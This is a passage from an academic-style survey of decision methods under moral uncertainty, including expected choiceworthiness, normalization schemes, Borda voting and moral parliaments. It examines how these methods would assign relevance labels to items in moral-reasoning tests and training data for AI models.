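MacAskill and Ord allow the options in MEC to be anything a person can choose, so a tester can apply MEC to the labels themselves, with "relevant" and "irrelevant" as the two options. The choice of label then depends on how bad it would be to penalize models for a correct judgment, compared with letting a prejudiced model pass.

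Let q be the credence that the feature is relevant, m the badness of wrongly labeling it irrelevant, and r the badness of wrongly labeling it relevant. "Relevant" is the better label if q × m > (1 − q) × r, or equivalently q > r / (m + r). In the captain's case, q is 0.60. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, so the tester should label kinship relevant. Averaging the rescue margins gave the opposite label from the same theories and credences because those margins apply to the captain's choice of whom to save rather than the tester's choice of label.

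The loss from a wrong label can also differ between theories. Suppose hospitals will use the test to train models that help allocate scarce beds. Under utilitarianism, a wrong "relevant" label might then be twice as bad as a wrong "irrelevant" label is under the other two theories, because favoring relatives would lead to more deaths. The expected loss is 0.40 × 2 = 0.80 from labeling kinship relevant and 0.60 × 1 = 0.60 from labeling it irrelevant, so the tester should choose "irrelevant". A theory with extreme losses could dominate this calculation too.

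This approach suits training data, where mistakes have consequences. It is less suitable for a public test, because the label no longer reflects what the tester believes. A tester who is 90% sure that a feature matters should still label it irrelevant if wrongly labeling it relevant would be more than nine times as harmful as wrongly labeling it irrelevant. The same item could need one label for comparing models and another for training them. Builders who use this approach should publish q and the harm they assign to each mistake with the label. They can also leave the item out, which is best when both labels have a high expected harm.

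### Bogosian's proposal and its implementation

In 2017 Kyle Bogosian proposed designing machines to be uncertain about morality and described an algorithm for doing so. Takeshita and colleagues set out its four steps:

1. Combine all theories whose scores are comparable into one, using their credence-weighted average.
2. For theories that only rank options, score each option by the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it.
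3. Divide each theory's scores by their standard deviation over a broad set of representative actions, so that each theory has an equal say.
4. Multiply by the credences, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total.

To implement it, they trained three copies of DeBERTa-v3, a language model from 2021, one each on the utilitarianism, deontology and virtue parts of the ETHICS dataset. They used the utilitarian model's output directly as a choiceworthiness score. For deontology, they used the model's estimated probability that an action is permissible for someone described only as "a human". For virtue, they used the model to pick the most fitting of 695 character traits for each action, then scored the action by how positive or negative that word is. They gave all three theories equal weight, reasoning that about equal numbers of philosophers support them.

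The team then tested the models on short examples from the commonsense part of ETHICS, where guessing would be right half the time:

| Method | Agreement with commonsense labels |
| --- | --- |
| Deontology model | 71.5% |
| Utilitarianism model | 76.5% |
| Virtue ethics model | 77.1% |
| All three combined by MEC | 82.3% |

They also asked three doctoral students in philosophy to judge the system's answers on 20 pairs of actions. Four pairs lacked the context needed to judge them. On the other 16, the students' judgments matched the combined system's answers in 14 cases and matched Delphi's in 13. Delphi is a model trained on commonsense moral judgments. A difference of one pair is too small to show which system is better. All three students thought neither system would help an ethics expert, because neither gives reasons.

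Combining predictors usually increases accuracy, whatever they are predicting, so the improvement to 82.3% doesn't require an explanation from moral philosophy. If three predictors with these accuracies made independent mistakes, a simple majority vote would be right about 84% of the time.

The score also measures agreement with ordinary opinion rather than correctness, because crowdworkers supplied the labels. Takeshita and colleagues note that common sense can be wrong and that a faithful model of a moral theory should sometimes disagree with it. The commonsense examples leave out controversial topics, and the team did not test dilemmas, so the results provide little evidence about features like kinship. The utilitarian model's training data also covered only one person's well-being at a time.

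The implementation also departs from Bogosian's third step. Because representative actions are hard to choose, the team divided each theory's scores by their standard deviation over only the options being compared. With two options, this makes every theory's margin the same size, so the method becomes a vote weighted by credence, just like MFO. In the captain's case, it would favor saving the daughter by 0.60 to 0.40 and make kinship relevant, which reverses the label from the original margins.

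### Other systems

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, build moral uncertainty into systems that plan sequences of actions. For each theory, they calculate the total future choiceworthiness expected after an action, assuming that the agent's later actions will follow the compromise between theories rather than that theory alone. A utilitarian assessment of making a promise, for instance, would have to allow for the chance that the agent will later keep it even if breaking it would have better consequences.

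Some later work avoids adding up amounts of choiceworthiness. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* examines Borda voting, which requires only rankings, as a way to maximize expected choiceworthiness. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), the people who must approve a system rank the theories by priority, with ties allowed. A lower-priority theory then can't outweigh a higher one, however high the stakes are under it. This prevents fanaticism from lower-priority theories, but it resembles the version of MFT in which less credible theories only break ties. Szabo and Modgil keep the weighted average and let the credences vary with the circumstances.

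These systems choose actions and don't label features. To get a relevance label from one, a tester would have to run it on both versions of an item, with the same credences or priorities, and compare its choices.

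## Comparing the strength of judgments across theories

In the captain's case, MEC made kinship irrelevant, but only because of the scale on which the tester wrote the theories' numbers. With credences of 0.40 in utilitarianism, 0.35 in duty-based ethics and 0.25 in virtue ethics, the expected margin in the daughter version was 0.10 in favor of the two strangers. Suppose the tester doubles every number for duty-based ethics and virtue ethics, so that their margins in this version are −1 instead of −0.5. The expected margin becomes

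0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × (−1) + 0.25 × (−1) = −0.20

The captain should now save the daughter but should still save the two in the stranger version, so kinship becomes relevant, even though no theory's verdict or credence has changed. If the tester multiplies the two theories' numbers by k, the expected margin is 0.40 − 0.30k, which is zero when k is 4/3, so a tester who can't say whether the scale is right to within a third doesn't know the label.

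To defend a value of k, the tester needs to compare how much is at stake according to one theory with how much is at stake according to another. This is called an intertheoretic comparison.

### Ordinal and cardinal theories

Some theories don't even support comparisons of strength among their own judgments. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, distinguishes ordinal theories from cardinal ones. An ordinal theory only ranks the options, so the scores 3, 2, 1 and 1000, 2, 1 represent it equally well. A cardinal theory also fixes the ratios between differences in choiceworthiness. Replacing its scores CW with a × CW + b, for any positive a and any b, preserves these ratios, much as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit preserves which of two temperature gaps is larger.

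The ratios usually come from what a theory implies about gambles. Suppose that, on the duty-based theory, saving two strangers for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a 2/3 chance of saving the daughter and a 1/3 chance of saving one stranger. Then saving the daughter is better than saving two strangers by half as much as saving two strangers is better than saving one. This gives the margins of −0.5 and +1 a meaning within the theory. But doubling all the theory's scores wouldn't change which gambles are equally good, so the gambles can't show how a duty-based unit compares with a utilitarian one.

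According to MacAskill and colleagues, Kant's ethics is plausibly ordinal. It ranks murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes little sense to ask which gap is larger. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, points out that the Ten Commandments don't even rank options. A tester whose duty-based theory takes either form has no numerical score, such as −0.5, to put into the average.

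Cardinal theories can be just as hard to compare with one another. On a theory of rights, it is wrong to kill one person to save fifty, while on utilitarianism it is wrong not to. MacAskill and colleagues see no intuitive answer to which theory has more at stake.

### Borda scores and range normalization

MacAskill and colleagues treat the problem as one of voting, with theories in place of voters and credences as the weights of their votes. For ordinal theories they recommend the Borda rule, which Bogosian's procedure also uses: an option's score on a theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, and credences weight the scores as in MEC. In their example, a judge is nearly sure that a murder suspect is innocent, but a crowd will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. Her credences and rankings are:

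| Theory | Credence | Ranking, from best to worst |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A form of utilitarianism | 0.35 | Convict, retrial, acquit |
| Commonsense morality | 0.34 | Retrial, acquit, convict |
| A duty-based theory | 0.31 | Acquit, retrial, convict |

MFT and MFO both recommend convicting him. The Borda rule recommends a retrial, which scores 0.68, compared with −0.08 for acquittal and −0.60 for conviction. This seems right because the judge is certain that a retrial is at least second best.

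Under the Borda rule, raising the credence in a theory also never makes the result worse according to that theory. This matters to anyone who recomputes labels with other credences. Many well-regarded voting rules lack this property, including every rule that always elects the option that would beat each of the others head to head, when there is one.

For cardinal theories, however, Borda scores discard information. Suppose options A, B and C score 10, 9 and 0 on one theory and 0, 90 and 100 on another, with equal credence in each. B is close to the top on both theories, yet all three options tie. Ted Lockhart's proposal keeps this information by giving every theory the same distance between its best and worst options. This is range normalization:

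normalized score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

B then gets 0.9 from both theories and wins, because A and C each get 1 from one theory and 0 from the other.

Because the formula uses only a theory's extremes, it favors theories that place nearly every option at one extreme or the other. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with 1% credence in an absolutist theory that sorts acts into permitted and forbidden, and 99% in a utilitarianism whose scale runs from 10 billion lives of agony to 10 billion lives saved. If the scales are normalized over all possible options, lying rather than telling the truth spans the whole absolutist scale, while saving a family makes only a minute difference on the utilitarian one. The formula therefore forbids this person to lie to a murderer at the door to save a family, and it would still do so if their credence in the absolutist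 theory were 0.000001%.

### Variance normalization

MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalize the variance of the theories' scores, which is the average squared distance from the mean. One subtracts a theory's mean score μ and divides by its standard deviation σ, the square root of the variance:

normalized score = (score − μ) / σ

Doubling all of a theory's scores also doubles σ, so the normalized scores stay the same and the factor k drops out.

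Their defense rests on a principle of "equal say", which holds that when nobody can compare two theories, each should influence the decision only in proportion to its credence. They make this precise in two ways, using mathematical results by Owen Cotton-Barratt. The first measures a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest uniform theory, meaning one on which all options are equally good. A uniform theory never affects the choice, so it has no influence. If one plots each theory as a point, with one axis for each option, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the values the theory assigns to the options, so equal influence requires equal variance.

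The second argument is based on the idea of voting power. If we don't know how credence will be distributed among the theories, adding a tiny amount to one theory will sometimes change the decision to one that is better according to that theory. Theories have equal influence if the expected improvement, measured on the normalized scale itself, is the same for each. Only variance normalization meets this condition.

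These results support using variance rather than range to give theories equal influence, but they don't show that the stakes are equally high according to each theory. MacAskill and colleagues use the variance method only where they think there is no fact about how the stakes compare.

Both Borda scores and variances depend on how one counts options. In one of their examples, a bystander can do nothing, flip a switch or push a man to stop a runaway trolley, and flipping the switch beats doing nothing by 0.50 to 0.40. If the switch can go left or right, with the same effect, doing nothing wins by 0.60 to 0.50. They solve this by giving each option a weight and dividing that weight when the option splits. A tester who lists the options for a test item must therefore decide which are variants of one another.

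The order of normalizing and averaging matters when some theories share a scale and others don't. Suppose theory 1 has a credence of 4/9 and ranks A above B above C. Theories 2 and 3 share a scale and have credences of 2/9 and 3/9. Theory 2 scores the options 20, 10 and 0, and theory 3 scores them 0, 10 and 20. Averaging theories 2 and 3 first produces a slight preference for C. Normalizing then makes that preference as large as theory 1's preference for A and gives it the combined credence of 5/9, so C wins. But if the credence in theory 2 falls to zero and the others rise in proportion, A wins with 4/7, so losing credence in a theory that favors A makes A win. Bogosian's procedure also averages comparable theories before normalizing, so it has this defect if these three options are the representative actions. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively recommend normalizing the shared scale as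 a whole and then averaging all the theories in one step, which makes A the winner in both cases.

### A fixed sum of choiceworthiness

In Leicht (2023), *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, each theory distributes the same total, s, over the available options:

normalized score = score × s / (sum of the theory's scores for all options)

The scores cannot be negative. Leicht aims to combine equal influence with sensitivity to stakes, since a theory on which little is at stake divides the total almost evenly among the options. For ordinal theories, he suggests scores that rise in equal steps from zero for the worst option.

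Suppose s is 100 and a score of zero means that nobody survives. In the daughter version, utilitarianism gives 2 to saving the two and 1 to saving the daughter, which become 66.7 and 33.3. The other two theories give 2 and 2.5, which become 44.4 and 55.6. The expected margin in favor of saving the two is 0.40 × 33.3 − 0.60 × 11.1 = 6.7, so kinship is irrelevant.

But a cardinal theory has no meaningful zero, because any constant b can be added to its scores without changing the theory. If the tester instead sets each theory's worse option to zero, as Leicht recommends for ordinal theories, utilitarianism gives all 100 points to the strangers and the other two theories give all 100 to the daughter. The expected margin is then −20, and kinship is relevant. The method keeps information about stakes only if someone can justify a particular zero point for each theory.

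### With two options, normalization becomes a vote

Most test items in this field offer two answers, and for these, variance normalization turns MEC into a vote, as it did for Takeshita and colleagues. Let a theory score the two options x and y. The mean is (x + y)/2, and each score lies |x − y|/2 away from it, so the standard deviation is also |x − y|/2. The normalized margin is

(x − y) / (|x − y|/2) = +2 if x is larger, −2 if y is larger

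A theory that barely prefers one option therefore gets the same margin as a theory on which thousands of lives depend on the choice. If theories that favor the first option have total credence p and those that favor the second have total credence q, the expected margin is 2(p − q), so the option with more credence always wins. Range normalization and the Borda rule have the same effect, with margins of ±1 and ±2. Giving the two options unequal weights doesn't help, because it changes every theory's standard deviation by the same factor.

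A theory that is indifferent between the options has a variance of zero, so normalizing its scores would mean dividing by zero. MacAskill and colleagues leave such a theory's scores as they are, which keeps its margin at zero. But if an edit moves utilitarianism from indifference to a margin of 0.001, its normalized margin jumps from 0 to 2. With a credence of 0.40, that shifts the expected margin by 0.80, the same amount as an edit that put a thousand lives at stake. A trivial change in welfare can therefore be labeled "relevant" in a closely balanced case.

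Normalizing each version separately also changes the exchange rate between theories from one version of an item to the other. In the stranger version, utilitarianism and duty-based ethics both have margins of 1, which become 2. In the daughter version, their margins of 1 and −0.5 become 2 and −2, so a duty-based unit counts twice as much as a utilitarian one. Hänni and Popper's theorem rules out such changes in weight from one choice to the next, and Gustafsson's argument about sequences of choices also applies to methods of this kind. The two versions of an item should share one exchange rate, just as they should share one set of credences.

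An edit that removes an option can also produce an odd result. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, a manager must choose among applicants A, B and C. The manager has credence 0.30 in a view that ranks them A, B, C; 0.30 in a view that ranks them B, C, A; and 0.40 in a view that ranks them C, A, B. The Borda rule picks C, but if A withdraws, B beats C by 0.60 to 0.40. A test item built from these two situations would be labeled "relevant" because the recommendation switches from C to B, even though none of the views changes its ranking of B and C.

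### Choosing a reference set

The alternative is to calculate each theory's variance over a broad reference set of cases and use the result for every item, which preserves differences in stakes between items. Takeshita and colleagues avoided choosing such a set by using only the options at hand, and MacAskill and colleagues tentatively favor the same approach. Their main practical reason is that nobody knows where an option ranks among all conceivable options.

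A tester could settle for a finite reference set, but the label may depend on its contents. Suppose the first candidate set contains four rescues, which save one, two, three or four strangers. All three theories score these 1, 2, 3 and 4, with a standard deviation of 1.12. The second set contains four donations, which save zero, one, two or three people abroad. Utilitarianism scores them 0, 1, 2 and 3, but the other theories give distant strangers half as much weight and score them 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, with a standard deviation of only 0.56. Dividing by this smaller number enlarges their margins in the captain's case. These are the results for the daughter version:

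| Method | Utilitarian margin | Margin of the other two theories | Expected margin | Kinship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original numbers | +1 | −0.5 | +0.10 | Irrelevant |
| Borda, or variance over the two options | +2 | −2 | −0.40 | Relevant |
| Range over the two options | +1 | −1 | −0.20 | Relevant |
| Variance over the rescues | +0.89 | −0.45 | +0.09 | Irrelevant |
| Variance over the donations | +0.89 | −0.89 | −0.18 | Relevant |
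| Fixed sum, zero if nobody survives | +33.3 | −11.1 | +6.7 | Irrelevant |
| Fixed sum, zero for the worse option | +100 | −100 | −20 | Relevant |

Replacing the rescues with the donations in the reference set reverses the label, even though the donations are unrelated to sinking boats or daughters. Using the test set as the reference set isn't neutral either, because adding items would change the labels on old ones. A builder who normalizes should fix the reference set before seeing any labels and publish it with the credences.

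### Shared judgments

All the methods so far use only the pattern of a theory's scores. MacAskill and colleagues argue that such methods can't show how theories really compare, even if they are useful when no comparison exists. Take two versions of utilitarianism that differ only in whether animals count. A human life naturally seems to have the same value on both. Suppose the best option is a world with 100 people and 800 animals, which scores 100 if only people count and 500 if animals count too. Range normalization shrinks the second scale to match the first, so the 100 people are worth 100 on one theory and only 20 on the other. Under this method, someone who starts to care about animals would have to care less about people.

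The natural view is to match the theories on something they share, and the original numbers in the captain's case follow this approach. All three theories have a margin of +1 for saving two strangers instead of one, which amounts to assuming that a stranger's life counts equally in all three.

This idea is hard to turn into a general rule. Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli each suggested finding a difference between options on which two theories agree and using it as the common unit. MacAskill and colleagues test this with utilitarianism and prioritarianism, which favors the worse off. In their example, a life's value is its length under utilitarianism and the square root of its length under prioritarianism. Annie and Betty are both 16, and a drug would give each of them nine more years. On both theories, saving both is twice as good as saving one. If the benefit of saving one is used as the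 common unit, one prioritarian unit (√25 − √16 = 1) equals nine utilitarian units. But if Annie and Betty are both 64, the prioritarian difference is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian units. The rule is inconsistent because it gives different conversion rates for the same two theories, and Sepielli has since abandoned it.

Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, also bases comparisons on the content of the theories, including the claims that explain their value assignments. He compares theories through the kinds of reason they share. If two theories both value beauty, one should assume, other things being equal, that beauty matters equally on both. MacAskill and colleagues raise a puzzle for this too. Suppose one unit of pleasure is worth one of knowledge on a first theory, one of knowledge is worth one of beauty on a second, and one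 of beauty is worth two of pleasure on a third. Then the three values can't all keep the same worth across theories. Tarsney answers that a person uncertain among these theories must have some belief that explains why a value counts for more on one than on another. MacAskill and colleagues object that this assumes people must have beliefs about such comparisons, which a skeptic denies.

Even when two theories clearly overlap, there may be more than one way to match their scales. MacAskill and colleagues describe Sophie, who gives extra weight to her family's welfare and then comes to think that everyone's welfare matters equally. She might conclude that her family matters only as much as she used to think strangers did, or that strangers matter as much as she used to think her family did. Both conclusions rank all options the same way, but the stakes are much higher under the second.

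The same choice arises with the captain, whose daughter counts as much as 2.5 strangers on duty-based ethics and virtue ethics. If a stranger's life on utilitarianism counts as much as the daughter's does on the other theories, the utilitarian margin rises to 2.5 and the expected margin to 0.40 × 2.5 − 0.30 = 0.70. Kinship comes out irrelevant on either match. To reach the label "relevant", the tester would need a reason to think that a stranger's life counts for more than 4/3 as much on the other two theories as on utilitarianism. One possible reason is that leaving someone to drown violates a claim to be rescued as well as reducing total welfare. Unlike choosing between the range and the variance, arguing about such reasons keeps the discussion on ethics.

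MacAskill and colleagues suggest that someone who is unsure about the scale can divide their credence among several versions of a theory with different amounts at stake. But the answer then depends on which theory's unit the tester holds fixed. Suppose the tester thinks the original table's numbers for duty-based ethics and virtue ethics are equally likely to need halving or tripling. The average factor is 1.75, so the expected margin is 0.40 − 0.30 × 1.75 = −0.125, and kinship is relevant. The tester could express the same uncertainty by leaving those numbers alone and either doubling the utilitarian numbers or dividing them by three. The average factor is then about 1.17, so the expected margin is 0.40 × 1.17 − 0.30 = 0.17, and kinship is irrelevant. The tester therefore needs a unit that isn't taken from any of the theories being compared.

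MacAskill and colleagues defend a universal scale of this kind by comparing choiceworthiness with mass. It makes sense to ask whether one physical theory assigns an object twice as much mass as another theory does. On one view in metaphysics, an object's mass is a property of the object itself, and facts about which objects are heavier follow from it. If degrees of choiceworthiness are similar, two theories can disagree about how much of the same quantity an option has. Physicists can measure mass by weighing objects, but even if a universal scale of choiceworthiness exists, a tester has only intuition to go on when placing a theory on it.

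### Borda voting on Moral Machine data

Every method above assumes that someone has already written each theory in a form that yields rankings or scores. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* examines this step with data from the Moral Machine experiment, a worldwide online survey about a self-driving car with failed brakes that must hit one group or another. Kuilman and his coauthors used the 51,122 respondents who answered all 13 dilemmas. For each respondent, they calculated how often the choices clearly fitted each of six principles. They treated these percentages as degrees of support and compared three ways of reaching a joint decision: majority vote, the Borda rule and MFT.

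Three of the principles were forms of utilitarianism. One minimized deaths among all sentient beings, including pets, another minimized human deaths, and the third maximized years of human life. The other three were forms of deontology, under which the car should sacrifice its own passengers, should not swerve, or should penalize people who break the law. The team left out virtue ethics because it is hard to express as a rule.

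Borda voting worked well on average, but its outcomes depended heavily on how the team had formulated the principles. For example, the result could depend on whether a utilitarian principle counts years of life or human deaths. The team assumed that children were 10, adults 35 and seniors 60, and that everyone would live to 85. Saving two adults therefore preserves more years of life than saving three seniors (100 versus 75), but saving the seniors prevents more deaths. If a tester changed the three seniors into adults, the change would be relevant when counting years but irrelevant when counting deaths. Normalization can't correct for this, because the disagreement arises before there are any scores. Kuilman and his coauthors conclude that developers should use such voting methods with caution and solve problems like this first.

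### Skepticism about comparison

Some philosophers think that no scale could be correct. James Hudson, like Gracely, held that the units of value in different theories are incomparable, and he called hedging between theories "quite impossible". Makins distinguishes two problems. The reference problem is that theories may measure different things, such as welfare and respect for rights, with no way to convert one into the other. The scale problem is that each theory's unit is arbitrary, even when both theories measure the same thing. If the skeptics are right, k has no correct value in the captain's case, and an expected margin of 0.10 reflects only the tester's choice of numbers.

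Brian Hedden adds that even natural comparisons lead to absurd results. Suppose a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness, so that total happiness doubles. If a unit of total happiness counts as much as a unit of average happiness, MEC favors the policy unless one is more than 99.9999999916% confident that only the average matters.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that hard cases show only that some comparisons fail. Other comparisons seem easy. For example, people understand the claim that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong and now thinks it outrageous, and this claim compares the strength of two moral views. In response to Hedden's example, they note that the physicist Edward Teller once raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Before anyone had done the calculations,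 that possibility would have dominated any estimate of the value of a first test, but nobody would conclude that destroying the planet must therefore be less bad. These replies are fairly convincing against the claim that comparison is never possible. They don't establish how utilitarianism compares with a duty-based theory that differs from it in many ways at once, which is the comparison a tester needs.

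MEC can't handle theories without numbers, it needs comparisons between theories, and theories with enormous stakes can dominate it. Makins attributes all three problems to MEC's use of the value that a theory assigns to an option. He would instead ask how much a person would want the option if the theory were true, then choose the option with the highest average desire, weighted by credence in each theory. These desires share a scale because they belong to one person. A person can also have them about a theory that contains no numbers, such as the Ten Commandments.

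In his example, a lottery winner has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial theory and 0.6 in one that favors family. Donating to a malaria charity scores 1,000 on the impartial theory and 40 on the other, while helping relatives scores 10 and 60. MEC favors the charity by 424 to 40. But suppose that when the winner imagines the impartial theory is true, the strength of their desire is only 30 for donating and 10 for helping relatives. If their desires when imagining the second theory is true match its scores, helping relatives wins by 40 to 36.

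One objection is that anyone who really judged a theory true would be moved as strongly as they should be under that theory, so extreme theories would dominate again. Makins answers that moral judgments may always provide some motivation without overriding everything else.

Makins's proposal suits a person deciding how to act better than it suits a test builder. He says explicitly that these desires may reflect self-interest as well as morality, since his account is about how to pursue one's ends. A test builder who would be devastated to lose a child might want the captain to save the daughter even supposing utilitarianism is true. Including that desire in the average would make the label partly reflect the builder's attachments, when it is supposed to reflect what matters morally.

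## Labeling by a moral parliament

A moral parliament is an imagined assembly in which each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain and then vote. It needs no exchange rate for converting one theory's values into another's, because a theory's power comes only from its number of delegates. With the credences used so far, an assembly of 100 has 40 delegates for utilitarianism, 35 for duty-based ethics and 25 for virtue ethics.

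### Delegates who believe in a lottery

Nick Bostrom sketched the moral parliament in *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009), a blog post about joint work with Toby Ord. He called it a metaphor that was probably not exactly correct. In his example, someone has a credence of 0.1 in total utilitarianism and 0.9 in egoism. The parliament decides that this person should live selfishly but donate part of their income to research on existential risks. The few utilitarian delegates win the donation by giving up their influence on issues they consider less important.

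Under ordinary majority rule they would have nothing to give up, since the egoists could outvote them on everything. Bostrom therefore added a trick, and Newberry and Ord built their preferred version of the parliament around it:

1. Each delegate has one vote on each motion.
2. Before voting, delegates may trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options or agree on a compromise.
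3. They vote in the belief that a lottery will pick the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes.
4. In fact, the option with the most votes wins.

Because the delegates believe a lottery will decide the vote, even 90 who agree expect a 10% chance of losing, so they have a reason to offer the other ten concessions. Real politicians would soon notice the deception, but these delegates are imaginary, so Newberry and Ord can stipulate that they don't.

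In their main example, Kira is choosing dinner. She would enjoy the pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. She divides her credence among four views:

| View | Credence | Permissible dishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only human welfare matters | 0.40 | Pork pie |
| Vertebrate welfare matters too | 0.30 | Linguine |
| All animal welfare matters | 0.10 | Curry |
| Eating pork is forbidden | 0.20 | Linguine or curry |

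MFT recommends the pie, and MFO recommends the linguine. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly choose the curry. Delegates for the last three views strongly oppose the pie, and delegates for the all-animals view also strongly oppose the clams, but no delegate strongly opposes the curry. If all 60 delegates who oppose pork vote for the curry, it beats the pie by 60 to 40.

Newberry and Ord concede that the example has too little detail for a formal verdict, and the curry could easily lose. The human-welfare delegates rank it last, so they would prefer any lottery to a certain curry and won't vote for it. The vertebrate-welfare delegates slightly prefer linguine, and because they falsely believe a lottery will decide the outcome, they see no danger in dividing the anti-pork vote. If they vote for linguine while the pork-forbidding delegates vote for curry, the pie gets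 40 votes and the other dishes get 30 each, so Kira eats the pie. The belief in a lottery encourages delegates to compromise, but it also keeps them from seeing when they need to combine their votes.

### A single item leaves little to bargain over

In the captain's case, the delegates vote on whether to label kinship relevant or irrelevant. The 40 utilitarian delegates vote "irrelevant" and the other 60 vote "relevant". Neither side has anything to offer the other, so "relevant" wins, as it does under MFO.

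Bargaining becomes possible if the ballot has a third option, such as leaving the item out of the test. Suppose each delegate gives a score of 1 to the label they favor, 0 to the opposite label and 0.7 to leaving the item out. The lottery between the two labels is worth 0.4 to the utilitarians and 0.6 to the others, so everyone prefers to leave the item out. If leaving it out were worth only 0.5, the majority would refuse, and the label would be "relevant".

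The third option could also be a soft label, which gives relevance as a degree, such as 0.6. If a delegate's loss is proportional to the distance between the soft label and the label they favor, 0.6 gives every delegate the same expected loss as the lottery, so nobody gains by agreeing to it. If the loss grows with the square of the distance, the utilitarians lose 0.36 instead of an expected 0.60, and the others lose 0.16 instead of 0.40, so everyone would accept 0.6. But everyone would also prefer any other value from about 0.37 to 0.77 to the lottery, so the tester needs a further rule to pick one.

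A tester could also add a compromise to the case itself. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) prompts a model to propose, in 25 words or fewer, a third course of action that preserves a core moral aim from each side. This could help someone facing a real dilemma, but adding an option to the lifeboat case creates a different item that needs its own label.

### Trading one label for another

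Delegates can also trade across items. Take the captain's case together with the case of the child who is either in front of you or in a distant country. Suppose the utilitarian delegates want "irrelevant" on both items and the other delegates want "relevant" on both. The utilitarians care more about distance, because it affects aid to millions of people, while the others care more about kinship. This is how much each side values getting its way, in its own units:

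| Item | Value of "irrelevant" to utilitarians | Value of "relevant" to the others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Captain: kinship | 1 | 4 |
| Child: distance | 4 | 1 |

Without a deal, the utilitarians expect 0.4 × (1 + 4) = 2 from the two lotteries, and the others expect 0.6 × (4 + 1) = 3. If they agree to label kinship relevant and distance irrelevant, each side gets 4, so all 100 delegates vote for this package. Each side compares only its own numbers, so doubling one side's numbers would not change the result. The deal depends on the delegates' mistaken belief that a lottery will decide each label. If the majority knew that the label with the most votes would win, it could win both items, worth 5 to it, and would refuse to trade.

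Now suppose the tester removes the captain's case. The utilitarians have nothing left to trade, so the vote on distance is 60 to 40 and the label on distance changes from "irrelevant" to "relevant", even though the story about the child and the credences are the same. A researcher who uses only half of the published items, or adds new ones, therefore can't assume the parliament would still choose the old labels.

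The agreed labels are also less accurate by the tester's own credences. Labeling both features relevant gives an expected 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 correct labels, while the traded package gives 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0. If one of the three theories is correct, the package must contain a mistake, because none of them makes kinship relevant and distance irrelevant. A trade like this makes sense for dividing influence over a model's training, but it is harder to defend for an answer key, because how much the utilitarians care about distance is not evidence that they are right about it.

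### Cycles, bundles and missing rules

Newberry and Ord's main worry is that a parliament's majorities can go round in a circle, as they do under MFO in Ursula's case. In their example, three theories with equal credence rank options A, B and C. The last column gives a version with labels:

| Theory | Ranking, from best to worst | The same ranking with labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T1 | A, B, C | Irrelevant, leave out, relevant |
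| T2 | B, C, A | Leave out, relevant, irrelevant |
| T3 | C, A, B | Relevant, irrelevant, leave out |

Two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The tester's credences can produce the same kind of cycle. Suppose T1 is utilitarianism, T2 is virtue ethics, and T3 is duty-based ethics. The virtue ethics delegates might think a yes-or-no label too crude, and the duty-based delegates might accept even a wrong label to keep family duties in the test. Then "irrelevant" beats leaving the item out by 75 to 25, leaving it out beats "relevant" by 65 to 35, and "relevant" beats "irrelevant" by 60 to 40.

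If the parliament votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the order of the votes decides the outcome. If the first vote is between the two labels, the parliament ends up dropping the item. If it is between "irrelevant" and dropping the item, the final result is "relevant", and if it is between "relevant" and dropping the item, the final result is "irrelevant". No voting rule removes this difficulty entirely. As *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* explains, Arrow's theorem implies that any voting rule without an element of chance or a dictator will either sometimes pick an option that everyone likes less than another, or make a choice between two options that can depend on how voters rank a third.

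Like MFO, a parliament that votes on each choice separately can reach a result that every theory considers worse than some alternative, because delegates cannot concede a minor issue now in exchange for a major one later. Newberry and Ord reply that bundling decisions reduces this problem. A single vote on everything would solve it, but nobody could work out the result. Even a test set of 1,000 items with two possible labels each allows about 10^301 combinations of labels. Newberry and Ord instead rely on common sense and convene the parliament for well-defined decisions with nontrivial moral stakes.

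They also argue that some inconsistency is almost unavoidable if a method is to avoid fanaticism. They cite Nick Beckstead's result that every approach to factual uncertainty is too reckless, too timid or inconsistent across choices. This is a reasonable defense of the parliament as a guide to action, but it does little to help a tester whose labels change with the order of the votes.

Another objection is that political theorists haven't agreed on a constitution the tester could borrow. Parliaments differ in how they set motions and count votes, and the three-label example shows how much these differences matter. Newberry and Ord accept that a complete specification may be as hard to find as the ideal form of government, but they don't consider this fatal. They add that the other methods are also parliaments with particular rules. MFT gives the largest party absolute power, MFO is a vote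 in which delegates approve every permissible option, and MEC has delegates score the options honestly and adds up the scores.

### Bargaining by formula

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the imagined debate with the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula from economics. It picks the option a with the highest value of

(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ(a) − dₙ)^pₙ

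Here uᵢ(a) is theory i's score for option a, and pᵢ is the credence in that theory. The number dᵢ is the theory's score for the disagreement point, the outcome if the bargainers fail to agree. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by k multiplies every option's result by the same factor, so the scale that decided the captain's case under MEC no longer matters. Splitting a theory into identical copies makes no difference either, because the copies' exponents add up to the original exponent.

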